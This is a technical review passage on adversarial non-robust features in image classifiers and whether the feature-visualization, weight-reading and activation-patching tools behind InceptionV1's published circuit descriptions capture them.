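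Nakkiran also describes a case in which fragility comes entirely from training. The images are all black or all white, with some pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A deep network trained until it fits 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, gives a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network becomes fragile because it memorises the wrong labels, and it stays robust if training stops early.

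Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results, but replied that fixing such flaws would not make a model robust if it still used non-robust features. They also thought the non-transferring attack supported their account of transfer. In their own experiments, attacks on the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from the fixed set, and Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend.

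Their reply distinguishes sensitivity from reliance. A standard model is sensitive to both kinds of perturbation, but relies only on patterns that help it classify ordinary images. If an attack moves a curve detector through a pathway like the ones Nakkiran found, the published description of the circuit has omitted a weakness, but nothing that contributes to accuracy. Low robust accuracy doesn't show whether a model relies on the patterns an attack exploits or is only sensitive to them.

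The claim that classifiers prefer non-robust features is also complicated by what happened when Nakkiran repeated the ordinary attack. With an L-infinity limit of eight brightness steps, the new classifier gave the true label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4% of the time, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. The preference evidently depends on the type and size of the attack or on details of training, rather than being a fixed property of neural networks.

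### Usefulness outside supervised classification

Li and colleagues object that a meaningless pattern can help a classifier if it correlates with the label, much as a secret mark planted in training images can trigger a chosen answer. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They tested three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

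They used rebuilt images like those from the standard model above, not the relabelled ones. After training a network by each method, they fitted a linear classifier to its activations and tested it on ordinary photographs. Each score is a fraction of what the same method achieves after training on the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the worst result for non-robust images was 0.31, compared with 0.79 for images rebuilt from a robust model. On a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust images scored 0.65 and robust ones 0.88 with supervised training. With diffusion training, non-robust images scored 0.14 and robust ones 0.86.

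Adversarial examples transferred well between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a particular training method.

The results are clear, but they don't fully support the conclusion. Methods without labels learn from the structure of the image itself, and the visible object dominates that structure in these images. A network trained to fill in a missing patch of a frog gains little from representing a faint pattern associated with dogs. The linear classifier then has to find the pattern in activations that may barely represent it, so a low score could mean that the pattern is faint rather than useless. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features taken from the networks trained without labels transferred just as badly,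 so the effect isn't limited to supervised models, but the same objection applies to that result.

The dispute over whether non-robust features are real features matters less for InceptionV1 than the paper's title suggests. InceptionV1 was trained with labels, so it could have learned a shortcut that works only for classifiers trained that way. Whether such a shortcut counts as a real feature doesn't affect whether a circuit description has to include it.

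### Named cues and fine detail

Other researchers test how well classifiers work without cues that people can name. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn, for both people and networks. They found that convolutional networks rely predominantly on local shape, though modern architectures and training methods can substantially reduce this reliance. This contradicts an influential hypothesis that convolutional networks mainly recognise texture, such as fur. The researchers object that earlier tests forced networks to choose between conflicting cues. They also found that models for medical images depend more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

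This result fits the published circuits, which contain many detectors for lines, curves and corners. If accuracy collapses without local shape, non-robust patterns elsewhere in the image can't sustain it by themselves. But local shape can also be non-robust, since a small perturbation can erase a short, faint edge. Suppressing a visible cue may also destroy fainter patterns that accompany it. The experiment measures how much accuracy drops when each of three familiar cues is suppressed, and any of those cues could include non-robust features.

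Frequency filtering similarly isolates fine detail. Participants in the *Distill* discussion reported that networks trained and tested on only the finest detail in photographs reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1%. The filtered images look plain grey to people, but the detail in them comes from the original photographs, not from an adversarial attack. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another case of networks learning from seemingly meaningless data.

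However, this result comes from networks trained on filtered images. It shows that fine detail alone could support half of ImageNet accuracy, but not that a standard model uses that detail when coarser cues are available. People cannot see the detail at its natural strength, but they can recognize it when the contrast of the filtered images is raised.

### The accuracy cost of adversarial training

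Adversarial training gives the most direct estimate of accuracy loss, because it penalises reliance on anything a small perturbation can change. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with standard models on clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images labelled correctly. For ImageNet, RobustBench lists 30 robust models and tests them with AutoAttack at an L-infinity limit of four brightness steps. Their average accuracy is 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack. Their clean accuracy averages 8.5 points below that of standard models with the same architecture, ranging from 20.5 points below to 0.4 above. The most robust model has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% accuracy under attack.

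Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for four strong robust models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, at the same limit:

| Robust model | Type | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 78.8% | 60.1% |
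| Swin-L | Transformer | 79.7% | 62.3% |

A loss of eight or nine points could understate or overstate how far standard models depend on non-robust features, so it doesn't show that the dependence is modest. It may understate the dependence because models can use robust features instead when non-robust ones are unavailable, as in the artificial task.

The accuracy lost through adversarial training may also be greater than the accuracy that depends on non-robust features, because the training does more than remove those features. A network trained this way may need more data. Ilyas and colleagues expect this, since ignoring part of the signal leaves less information in each training image. Adversarial training can also introduce new weaknesses. One contribution to the *Distill* discussion reported that it reduced accuracy on images with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%, a drop that removing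 non-robust features alone would not obviously explain.

The gap also depends on the choice of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel found an average gap of 7.6 points between models of matching or similar architecture for an L-infinity limit of eight brightness steps, but only 3.5 points for an L2 limit of 0.5. With very weak adversarial training, the gap can change sign. *RobustART* (2021) reports that training against perturbations of half a brightness step raised the clean accuracy of transformers and lowered that of convolutional networks. Reliance on non-robust features cannot be negative, so at least part of the change in accuracy must come from something else, perhaps more varied training images.

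For ImageNet, Bunzel took many of the standard models' scores from older published training recipes, although better recipes now exist. Three of the four robust models that Reznik and colleagues tested were trained with 300 passes through the data and strong image augmentation. If the standard model has the weaker recipe, the comparison understates how much accuracy robust training loses. Training both models with the same recipe and changing only the size of the perturbations would measure that loss more cleanly.

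Robust models also retain some fragile or unfamiliar patterns, so their accuracy doesn't come only from human-readable features. On average, the ImageNet models on RobustBench lose over a third of their correct answers under attack. Reznik and colleagues instead compared robust models' answers with people's. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model in a disagreeing pair matched people about half the time, but this is weak evidence of a mismatch because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two models, so their average must be 50%. Better evidence comes from 17 robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

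The pictures were designed to produce disagreement, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. But the gap shows that robust models still use some features people don't recognise, so the eight or nine points can't be the accuracy lost by giving up all of them.

### The share of non-robust features in a decision

A faithful circuit description has to give the correct decision share, and none of these experiments measures it directly. Adversarial attacks show how far non-robust features can push a decision, which may be further than they usually do. An attack that adds non-robust signal for "cat" to a picture of a dog almost always makes a standard model answer "cat", even though the dog is still visible. But the attack selects the most effective patterns and can make them much stronger than they are in a real cat photograph.

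A fairer test would combine the robust features of one photograph with the non-robust features of another, both at their natural strength, and record which the model follows. Images rebuilt from a robust model roughly fit this description. Springer and colleagues tested ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers on such images, and the classifiers kept more than half of their above-chance accuracy. In most cases, the classifiers must have followed the robust features of the photograph that supplied the label, not what remained of the starting photograph.

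This result is nearly the opposite of the one on the artificial task, where the non-robust inputs almost always determine the answer when the two kinds conflict. It is the best available sign that robust features strongly influence a standard model's ordinary decisions. The evidence is indirect, because rebuilding an image may weaken the starting photograph's non-robust features or add some from the photograph that supplies the label. The test also counts only the model's answers, so it can't show how close each decision was. Running it on InceptionV1, with a robust ImageNet model to rebuild the images, would directly test the network whose circuits are in question. If InceptionV1 usually classified the rebuilt images by the starting photograph instead, its curve, fur and dog-head circuits would explain much less of its behaviour than their clear structure suggests.

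## Whether the tools for finding circuits filter out non-robust features

If InceptionV1 relies substantially on non-robust features, its published circuits should contain traces of them, unless the tools used to find those circuits filter them out. Researchers used optimised images, photographs that excite a neuron, labels assigned by eye, drawn stimuli and the largest weights. A tool might never display a non-robust pattern, or it might display one that nobody recognises. The second failure is less serious, because researchers can still see that there is something to explain.

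### From noise to a picture

Feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image. It starts from random noise x, computes how the neuron's activation a(x) would change with each pixel value, and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η · ∇a(x)

Here η is the step size. An adversarial attack takes the same kind of step, but it raises the loss instead of a neuron's activation and stays close to a given photograph.

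Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that this plain version doesn't really work. The image fills with fine patterns that look meaningless but strongly excite the neuron. After enough steps, some of what the neuron detects in photographs tends to appear too, but these patterns still dominate. Olah et al. think the patterns are closely related to adversarial examples.

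They trace part of it to layers that skip positions. InceptionV1's first layer moves its 7-by-7 window two pixels at a time, so some pixels fall under 16 windows and others under only 9 or 12. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from each window, so it tends to be uneven in a checkerboard pattern. Pooling adds to the unevenness because only the largest value in each neighbourhood passes any gradient back. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) studied the same kind of operation in networks that generate images and found that even networks with evenly overlapping windows often learn weights that cause similar artifacts.

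The gradient accurately measures how the activation changes, so the neuron does respond to the noise. But if the layout of the layers causes the response, it may have nothing to do with the label. The noise would then resemble the perturbations that Nakkiran built to fool one network but give another network nothing useful to learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and separates them from attacks that exploit non-robust features. A raw visualization could contain both kinds of pattern, and they might look the same.

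### What each constraint removes

The most direct remedy is to penalise fine detail. One can subtract a multiple of the differences between neighbouring pixels from the objective, or blur the image at every optimisation step. Both suppress anything that changes quickly from pixel to pixel, including checkerboard artifacts, useful faint textures and real edges. *Feature Visualization* and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) both identify the loss of edges as a drawback.

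Random transformations are more selective. Before every step of the 2017 recipe, the program pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern therefore builds up only if it excites the neuron under most of these changes. For example, a unit at a fixed place that multiplies neighbouring pixels by +1 and −1 in turn is excited most by one-pixel stripes, but the same stripes moved one pixel sideways inhibit it just as much. Over many random shifts the steps cancel, and no stripes form. A curve detector, however, is still excited almost as much when a broad arc moves by one pixel.

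Scaling and rotation suppress patterns whose distant parts must stay precisely aligned. A point 100 pixels from the centre moves 5 pixels under the largest scaling and about 9 under the largest rotation. Resampling the image also blurs its finest detail.

Shifts matter less when the program maximises a neuron's activation over the whole image, as it did for most of the 2017 pictures. The same weights apply at every position, so a shifted pattern can activate the neuron at another position. Layer 3b has one position for every eight pixels in each direction, so a shift of exactly eight pixels changes almost nothing. Other shifts still suppress a pattern that activates the neuron only when it sits at a particular offset within those eight pixels.

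Shifts cause more trouble when the target is a single position. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) could not reliably reach a high activation in the central neuron with large shifts. It dropped the shifts in some early layers, accepting less readable pictures in exchange for more accurate activations.

A Fourier parameterization describes the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of each pixel:

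x = F⁻¹( s(f) · z(f) ), with s(f) proportional to 1/f

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, f is a wave's frequency, and z holds the numbers that the program adjusts. A plain gradient step changes each wave in the image by its gradient times s², so detail ten times finer grows a hundred times more slowly. (Adam, the optimiser used in 2017, evens out the steps and reduces this to roughly ten times.)

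The best possible image is the same in either description, so it can still contain fine detail. But the search stops after 2,560 steps, well before it converges. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the new description only speeds up the search or leads it to a different kind of image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also raises the possibility that it leads to a different kind of image.

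Fine detail can survive these constraints. It appears clearly on one side of the boundary in optimised images of high-low frequency detectors, because those neurons respond to it strongly and consistently. The constraints are most likely to remove fine patterns that have a weak effect or depend on exact position. Circuits researchers often optimise several images to differ from one another, but this doesn't recover these patterns because the same constraints apply to every image.

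Newer methods still use such constraints. *VITAL* (2025) adds penalties to reduce noise when it visualizes neurons in middle layers. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies the technique to image generators, describes the goal as keeping the search "on the human-interpretable manifold", so the constraints are meant to select for images people can interpret.

### The recipe behind the published circuits

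One of the critics who posted their worries about static on an AI safety forum noticed that the Circuits articles don't list the constraints they use, and asked Olah by email. The critic was mainly concerned about a learned prior, in which a second network trained on photographs keeps the image realistic. That makes it hard to know whether a dog's face in the picture came from the neuron or the second network.

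Olah replied that the Circuits work used only padding, shifts, scaling and rotation, and occasionally a penalty on high frequencies to improve appearance. The critic was then less concerned, and accepted that the high-frequency patterns seemed to be an artifact of strided convolution and pooling. But the critic still thought the noise was consistent with adversarial examples, and had not seen anyone visualize the features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

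The reply resolves the concern about the learned prior. It is a weaker answer for non-robust features, because images made this way can't contain a pattern that a small shift destroys, whether the pattern is an artifact or something the network uses.

Random shifts may remove mostly artifacts. Photographers don't line up their subjects with a network's eight-pixel grid, so a pattern that helps classify new photographs should work at many positions. A useful non-robust feature should therefore survive random shifts better than an accident of the architecture does. But a network could use a family of fine patterns, each of which works only at its own position. Random shifts would suppress every pattern in the family, even though the family as a whole is useful.

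Olah also told the critic that for VGG, another image classifier, a small L2 penalty on pixel values is enough to produce meaningful-looking pictures. This is better evidence than the list of transformations, because an L2 penalty limits the image's overall strength without favouring coarse patterns over fine ones. A useful follow-up would be to check how many of VGG's neurons this holds for, and whether any of InceptionV1's behave the same way.

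Some decisions on ordinary photographs depend on changes as small as those used in feature visualization. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found 2,140 that only the robust model classified correctly. When they cropped 2% from the images and enlarged the rest to the original size, 738 photographs left this group and 873 new ones joined it. The enlargement is well within the 5% random scaling used in feature visualization, so whatever decided those cases would tend to average out of an optimised image.

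They believe that fine patterns misled the standard model, and that these patterns work only with the coarse structure of the same photograph. When they removed the fine detail, the model got 31.8% of the 2,140 photographs right. When they added that detail to other photographs, the misleading label carried over in only 0.17% of cases, barely more than chance for 1,000 classes. If they are right, a non-robust pattern may have no effect by itself, and a search that starts from noise would also have to build the supporting structure.

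But the standard model may have only narrowly misclassified many of these photographs. It scored zero on them by construction, so any change could only raise its score. Painting over a 2% border also made some of its answers correct, though this leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Comparing the filter with an unrelated change of the same size would show how much of the improvement is due to fine detail.

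### When an optimised image is a reliable guide

A visualization can misrepresent what a neuron detects even if no constraint has removed anything. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a circuit of six units to InceptionV1. One unit distinguishes photographs from visualizations in progress with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the signal of a feather detector when the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut detector when it is a visualization. The output unit therefore detects feathers in practice, but its visualization shows a doughnut. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

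They also made the optimised images for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical, without changing the network's accuracy. They did this by adding units that stay inactive unless the activation exceeds anything photographs cause. Nobody planted such units in InceptionV1, but the method relies on the fact that optimised images excite neurons in ordinary networks far more strongly than photographs do. A neuron may behave differently at that extreme than it does in normal use.

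Geirhos and colleagues tested an unaltered InceptionV1 by making a picture to excite each class output and comparing the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by real photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The pictures scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the network processed a picture made to excite the "cat" output about as differently from a cat photograph as it would a photograph of a pizza.

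Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence is good for class outputs but weaker for the curve detectors, which sit only a few layers from the pixels and whose visualizations the check didn't cover. A class visualization could also differ from photographs in colour and layout, which would lower the similarity even if the visualization contained the right parts.

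Their theoretical result applies to any neuron. Suppose someone knows only which images give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Consider two weighted sums whose inputs lie between 0 and 1:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both f and g reach their maximum of 1 when both inputs are 1, and their minimum of 0 when both inputs are 0. But for the input (1, 0), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. So we can't tell from the extremes even whether the activation for this input is nearer the top or the bottom of its range. Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks in general and for several simpler kinds of function.

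The result rules out guaranteed conclusions from the picture alone, but it doesn't rule out good guesses. Circuits researchers also have the weights as evidence. Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualizations are useful for exploring a network but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis.

Pictures can also give a wrong impression of how much each feature matters. For the earlier classifier that combines x₁ with 10,000 weak inputs, an image optimised under a fixed L2 norm would make x₁ 49 times as bright as any weak input. The weak inputs would look like a faint background, although together they supply most of the evidence.

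### Photographs, labels and drawings

Photographs that excite a neuron go through no frequency penalty or random rotation, so any non-robust pattern in them reaches the neuron at its natural strength. The difficulty is in naming what the photographs have in common. If a faint texture always accompanies fur, the top photographs will all show fur, and a person looking at them would have no reason to mention the texture. *Diverse feature visualizations of early layers of CNNs* (2018) notes that the common features of such image patches can be hard to identify even without this complication.

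Among the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron, the ones that don't fit the apparent pattern are the most informative. One neuron in layer 4a looked at first like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of optimised images pointed to fur instead, and the photographs that activated the neuron included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. A top photograph that had nothing visibly in common with the rest would suggest that the neuron responds to a pattern people can't see, but it wouldn't show what the pattern is.

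Sparse autoencoders find directions that nobody would think to inspect, but researchers still have to name them. Gorton did this mainly with photographs and feature visualization, so the names are open to the same errors.

Of these tools, only labelling by eye, as Cammarata did for neuron 3b:379, measures how much a description leaves out. A non-robust response would appear as activation without a visible curve, so it could be part of the 45% that his labels left unexplained. The filtering came afterwards, when the team used optimised images to look for the missing curves.

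Drawn stimuli can only test patterns that someone chose to draw. They still exposed the fragility of the curve detectors, because the team varied orientation and curvature in steps small enough for the drawings to act as a crude adversarial attack. *Curve Detectors* reports the same fragility in other families of neurons, as early as the edge detectors in the network's second layer. The drawings show that a tiny change has a large effect, but not whether the network uses this sensitivity.

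Optimised images of curve detectors also show unexplained short perpendicular lines, called "combing". These appear in many models, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They might come from clock markings and wheel spokes, or curve detectors might help to detect fur. Combing could also be a side effect of how the network builds its line detectors. *Curve Detectors* asks whether it might be a non-robust feature, and whether it persists in robust models. So the recipe for optimised images doesn't hide every candidate for a non-robust feature, and a candidate need not look like static.

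### The largest weights

Reading every weight would not filter out any features, but in practice researchers read only the largest weights. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, explain that there is usually a long tail of small weights that is impractical to inspect. They don't know how much they miss by leaving it out, but suspect it could be important because so many neurons have several meanings. A non-robust feature made of thousands of weak contributions would be in that tail.

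Even a large weight means little unless we know what the neurons at each end detect. Voss and colleagues usually label each neuron with its optimised image, and they compare these images to automatic variable names in a computer program. If the image for a neuron in layer 3a omits part of what excites it, a diagram of the curve circuit will omit it too. The weights are independent evidence of how neurons are connected, but not of what each neuron responds to.

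Researchers also multiply weights across layers to see how an early neuron affects a later one, but this can hide an influence completely. For example, neuron 3b:345 detects boundaries with fine detail on either side. A neuron two layers earlier that responds to fine detail excites 3b:345 in some contexts and inhibits it in others, and the two effects cancel in the multiplied weights. Non-robust signals that depend on context could disappear in the same way.

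Voss and colleagues hoped that networks with fewer connections would make the tail of small weights easier to deal with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues later trained language models with most weights fixed at zero and found circuits whose parts often match natural concepts. But a network trained this way may have learned a different solution, so we can't use it to determine what the small weights do in InceptionV1.

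### Attempts to show a non-robust feature

Visualizing a linear model requires no filtering, because the gradient of a weighted sum of pixels is the same for every image and the weights can be displayed directly as an image. This let Goh display the useful, non-robust feature that separates trucks from frogs. Ilyas and colleagues welcomed this as progress towards visualizing the features in their own experiments.

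Goh's feature would be a good test of the standard recipe because it is a sum of mostly fine patterns with a fixed position, which random shifts and a frequency penalty should both suppress. A blurred or nearly empty picture would confirm that the recipe can hide a feature known to be useful.

Goh's other example shows why such pictures need careful interpretation. It mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, so the non-robust part of its picture is a pattern that predicts nothing.

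In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, so a picture of the gradient for one image is incomplete. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averages the perturbations that several networks produce for the same photograph. This tends to cancel the noise specific to each network and reveals recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a frog. So some of what looks like static must contain visible structure. But a frog shape could come from robust features that the attack also changes, and it doesn't explain the part of the perturbation that still looks like noise.

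Recent work has mostly located non-robust features without describing them. Mouton and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the answers of a robust and a standard classifier on a kidney scan. The robust model's map concentrated on the relevant anatomy, while the standard model's looked almost like noise and changed markedly after a small perturbation. Zhang and colleagues narrowed the search to a band of frequencies but didn't identify a pattern within it. Elimadi could list the non-robust features exactly, but only because they were inputs to a toy model.

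Sparse autoencoders may offer the best chance of finding a non-robust feature in a real classifier, because they don't require a feature to look like anything recognizable. But Gorton and Lewis found that autoencoders reconstruct standard networks less accurately than robust ones, so they leave out more of the networks where researchers would look for non-robust features. Researchers could check what is missing by training a linear classifier to predict the label from the reconstruction error alone, then testing whether small perturbations change its predictions.

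## What adversarial perturbations do inside known circuits

A perturbation that changes a classifier's answer must change some intermediate activations. It could work through neurons that nobody has described and leave the curve, fur and dog-head detectors almost unchanged, or it could push those detectors to the wrong values. Researchers can check which happens by recording and overwriting activations, which they can do for any neuron in a network such as InceptionV1.

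### Fragile curve detectors

"Curve Detectors" gives the first sign that perturbations can act through the neurons it describes. It plots their responses to drawn curves as heat maps, which mostly show the triangle one would expect, since a tightly bent curve contains more orientations than a nearly straight one and so excites a detector over a wider range. But the triangles are wispy, because neighbouring drawings that a person can barely tell apart sometimes produce activations several standard deviations apart.

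The drawings varied in only two ways, but an attacker controls all 150,528 pixel values, so the team expected worse perturbations to exist. The second layer's edge detectors, known as Gabor filters, already show the same fragility.

This makes it hard to divide the network into robust circuits that people have described and a non-robust remainder that they have missed. A bold arc is about as robust a pattern as an image can contain, but the neuron's activation can be fragile even if "curve detector" is the right description. An adversary may be able to make the network misread a curve without using any undescribed neurons. The finding also fits the view of Springer and colleagues that robust and non-robust features are entangled.

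It's less clear how much this fragility affects the label. The drawings excite the detectors by up to 24 standard deviations, so a neuron could lose several standard deviations and still fire more strongly than it does for almost any photograph. Some of the wisps may also come from how a thin line falls on the pixel grid, since InceptionV1's first layer skips every other position. The team did not measure whether the swings changed the network's label. They recommended attacking single neurons in the early layers, where a researcher can follow the whole circuit back to the pixels.

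Such an attack on a photograph would also show which connections carry the effect. For a small perturbation, the change in a curve detector's activation before the ReLU is approximately

Δa = the sum over neurons n and positions p of w(n, p) · Δh(n, p)

Here w(n, p) is the weight from neuron n in layer 3a at position p in the window, and Δh(n, p) is the change in that neuron's activation. The attack would be acting through the curve circuit as described if most of the sum came from the large weights along the arc, and through unexplained connections if most came from the thousands of small weights.

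### Combing

The team left open whether combing, the curve detectors' response to short perpendicular lines, is a non-robust feature. Combing also appears in line detectors and in other neurons built from line detectors. In an experiment on a macaque's visual cortex, one of the images that most excited a neuron showed a similar pattern, a circle with lines sticking out of it.

One proposed explanation is that combing is a by-product of the wiring. A line detector should respond to a single strong line but not to a repeating texture, so it must suppress its response to parallel lines nearby. In InceptionV1, perpendicular lines inhibit the edge detectors in the second layer. If those edge detectors inhibit a later neuron, then a perpendicular line excites that neuron by reducing the inhibition.

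Combing would count as a useful non-robust feature only if it helped predict the label on ordinary images and stopped doing so under attack. It could help prediction if it is a cue for wheels, clocks or fur, but probably wouldn't if it is a by-product. The most direct test would be to remove the weights that cause combing and measure the change in accuracy on ordinary images.

Whether combing is fragile depends on the size of the attack. Ten lines, each six pixels long and one pixel wide, cover 60 pixels, or 180 colour values. An L2 limit of 3 lets an adversary change each of those values by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to draw visible lines. An L-infinity limit of four brightness steps allows a change of only 0.016 per value, so the lines would be very faint. If combing proved to be a useful non-robust feature, it would be one people can see and name.

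### Swapping clean activations into an attacked network

Activation patching tests what a neuron contributes to a wrong answer. The researcher runs the network on a clean image and stores its activations, then runs it on the attacked version with one neuron's activations replaced by the stored ones. If the original answer returns, the change in that neuron was essential to the attack.

Rathi and Yu (2024), in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student project at Stanford, applied this method to GoogLeNet. They used 256 ImageNet photographs, of which the network classified 74.22% correctly. They attacked each photograph with ten steps of projected gradient descent, aiming for a random wrong label, and accuracy fell to zero. They measured recovery by the margin m, the score of the original label minus the score of the attack's label:

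patch effect = (m_patched − m_attacked) / (m_clean − m_attacked)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean margin.

In the first experiment, they patched every neuron in the convolutional layers, one at a time. Usually one neuron had a much larger effect than the rest. In one example, a neuron near the end of the network had an effect of 0.208, while the average over all neurons was 0.002. Across the 256 images, the largest effect exceeded the average by about 0.2.

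No neuron played this role for every attack. The 256 images had 184 different best neurons between them. When Rathi and Yu attacked one photograph towards 256 labels, they found 54 different best neurons, and when they attacked 256 photographs towards one label, they found 87. The best neuron therefore seems to depend on both the image and the target label.

Of the 256 best neurons, 254 were in layer 32 or later. GoogLeNet has 57 convolutional layers by this numbering, and the block corresponding to the curve detectors' layer ends at layer 15. Rathi and Yu conclude that the network processes clean and attacked images similarly at first, and that attacks exploit neurons in later layers.

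That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The perturbation enters through the pixels, so it must pass through the early layers to reach the late ones. Restoring every neuron in layer 3b would fully restore the clean answer, because everything after 3b depends only on its output. If the attack were spread evenly over that layer's 480 neurons, restoring one would have an effect of about 1/480, or 0.002. The experiment shows that an attack's effect is concentrated in fewer neurons in late layers than in early ones, but the effect could still begin with small errors in hundreds of early neurons, including curve detectors.

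Patching one neuron at a time is also best suited to features that belong to single neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this kind of patching as a special case of replacing the activity in a chosen subspace, which can also be a direction spread over many neurons. If an attack shifts a layer's activity along such a direction, patching a single neuron removes only a small part of the shift.

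In the second experiment, Rathi and Yu looked for small circuits instead of single neurons. They used an automated method that works through the network and discards any neuron whose patch effect is below a threshold they set at 0.1. Most of the resulting circuits had two or three neurons, the largest had 11, and almost all the neurons were in the last 20 layers. Patching a whole circuit had an average effect of 0.261. The circuits were so small partly because the threshold discards any neuron that carries only a minor part of the attack.

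An effect of 0.261 is often too small to restore the right answer. Suppose the original label leads by 10 points on the clean image and trails by 10 after the attack. The patch would then reduce the deficit to about 5 points, and only an effect above 0.5 would put the original label back in front. Some circuits did much better, and in one case patching changed the prediction from "ox" back to "wooden spoon" with 99.83% confidence. But on average, most of the attack's effect remained, so Rathi and Yu's claim that the effect is localised to a neuron or a small circuit is too strong.

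In the third experiment, they adjusted the pixels of each attacked image until the best neuron's activations came close to their clean values, while keeping the image close to the attacked one. GoogLeNet then classified 21.86% of the images correctly. It gave 22.66% the same label as the clean image and only 7.03% the attack's label, so about 70% received some other label. Adversarial images can be fragile, and a further small change may disrupt the attack regardless of which neuron the change targets. Repeating the procedure with a randomly chosen neuron would show how much the choice of neuron matters.

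None of the three experiments compares the important neurons with the published circuits. They also used a differently trained copy of the network, so its neuron numbers don't match the published ones. Patching the described neurons as a group would be a more direct test. One could run InceptionV1 on a clean photograph and replace the activations of only the described neurons in layer 3b with their activations on the attacked version. If the network then misclassified the photograph, the attack could act through those neurons alone. If patching only the undescribed neurons also caused an error, the attack could bypass the described ones. Both could happen, which would mean that changing either group is enough to cause an error.

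### Circuits that must hold under perturbation

Another approach is to look for a circuit that still matches the network when the image changes. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove this match mathematically rather than testing it on a sample of attacks. Their circuits are sets of network parts, with no human description of the mechanism. They find a circuit by going through the network's parts in order and deleting each part if the rest still gives nearly the same output.

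The ordinary version of this search checks the output on three sample images of the same class. The stricter version requires

| f_C(z) − f_G(z) | ≤ δ for every image z within ε of a sample image

Here f_G(z) is the full network's score for the correct class, f_C(z) is the circuit's score with all other parts set to zero, and ε is an L-infinity limit. There are infinitely many images within this limit, so Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the network into one larger network and use a verification program to bound the difference between their scores. They keep any part whose removal the program cannot certify as safe.

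The last two columns of the results compare ordinary circuits with those that passed the stricter test:

| Task | Ordinary circuits that hold under perturbation | Average size of ordinary circuits | Average size of certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters |
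| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters |

Most of the ordinary circuits matched the network on the sample images but not on every nearby image. This shows, on a small scale, the main worry about published circuits: they can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still omit parts that matter under attack. The certified circuits for traffic signs were barely larger than the ordinary ones, so which parts a circuit includes can matter more than how many.

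The failure rate depends on how closely the circuit has to match. On handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried a looser condition, which required the winning class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, and 73% of the ordinary circuits met it. Many of the failures under the stricter condition may therefore be changes in the score that would not affect the answer.

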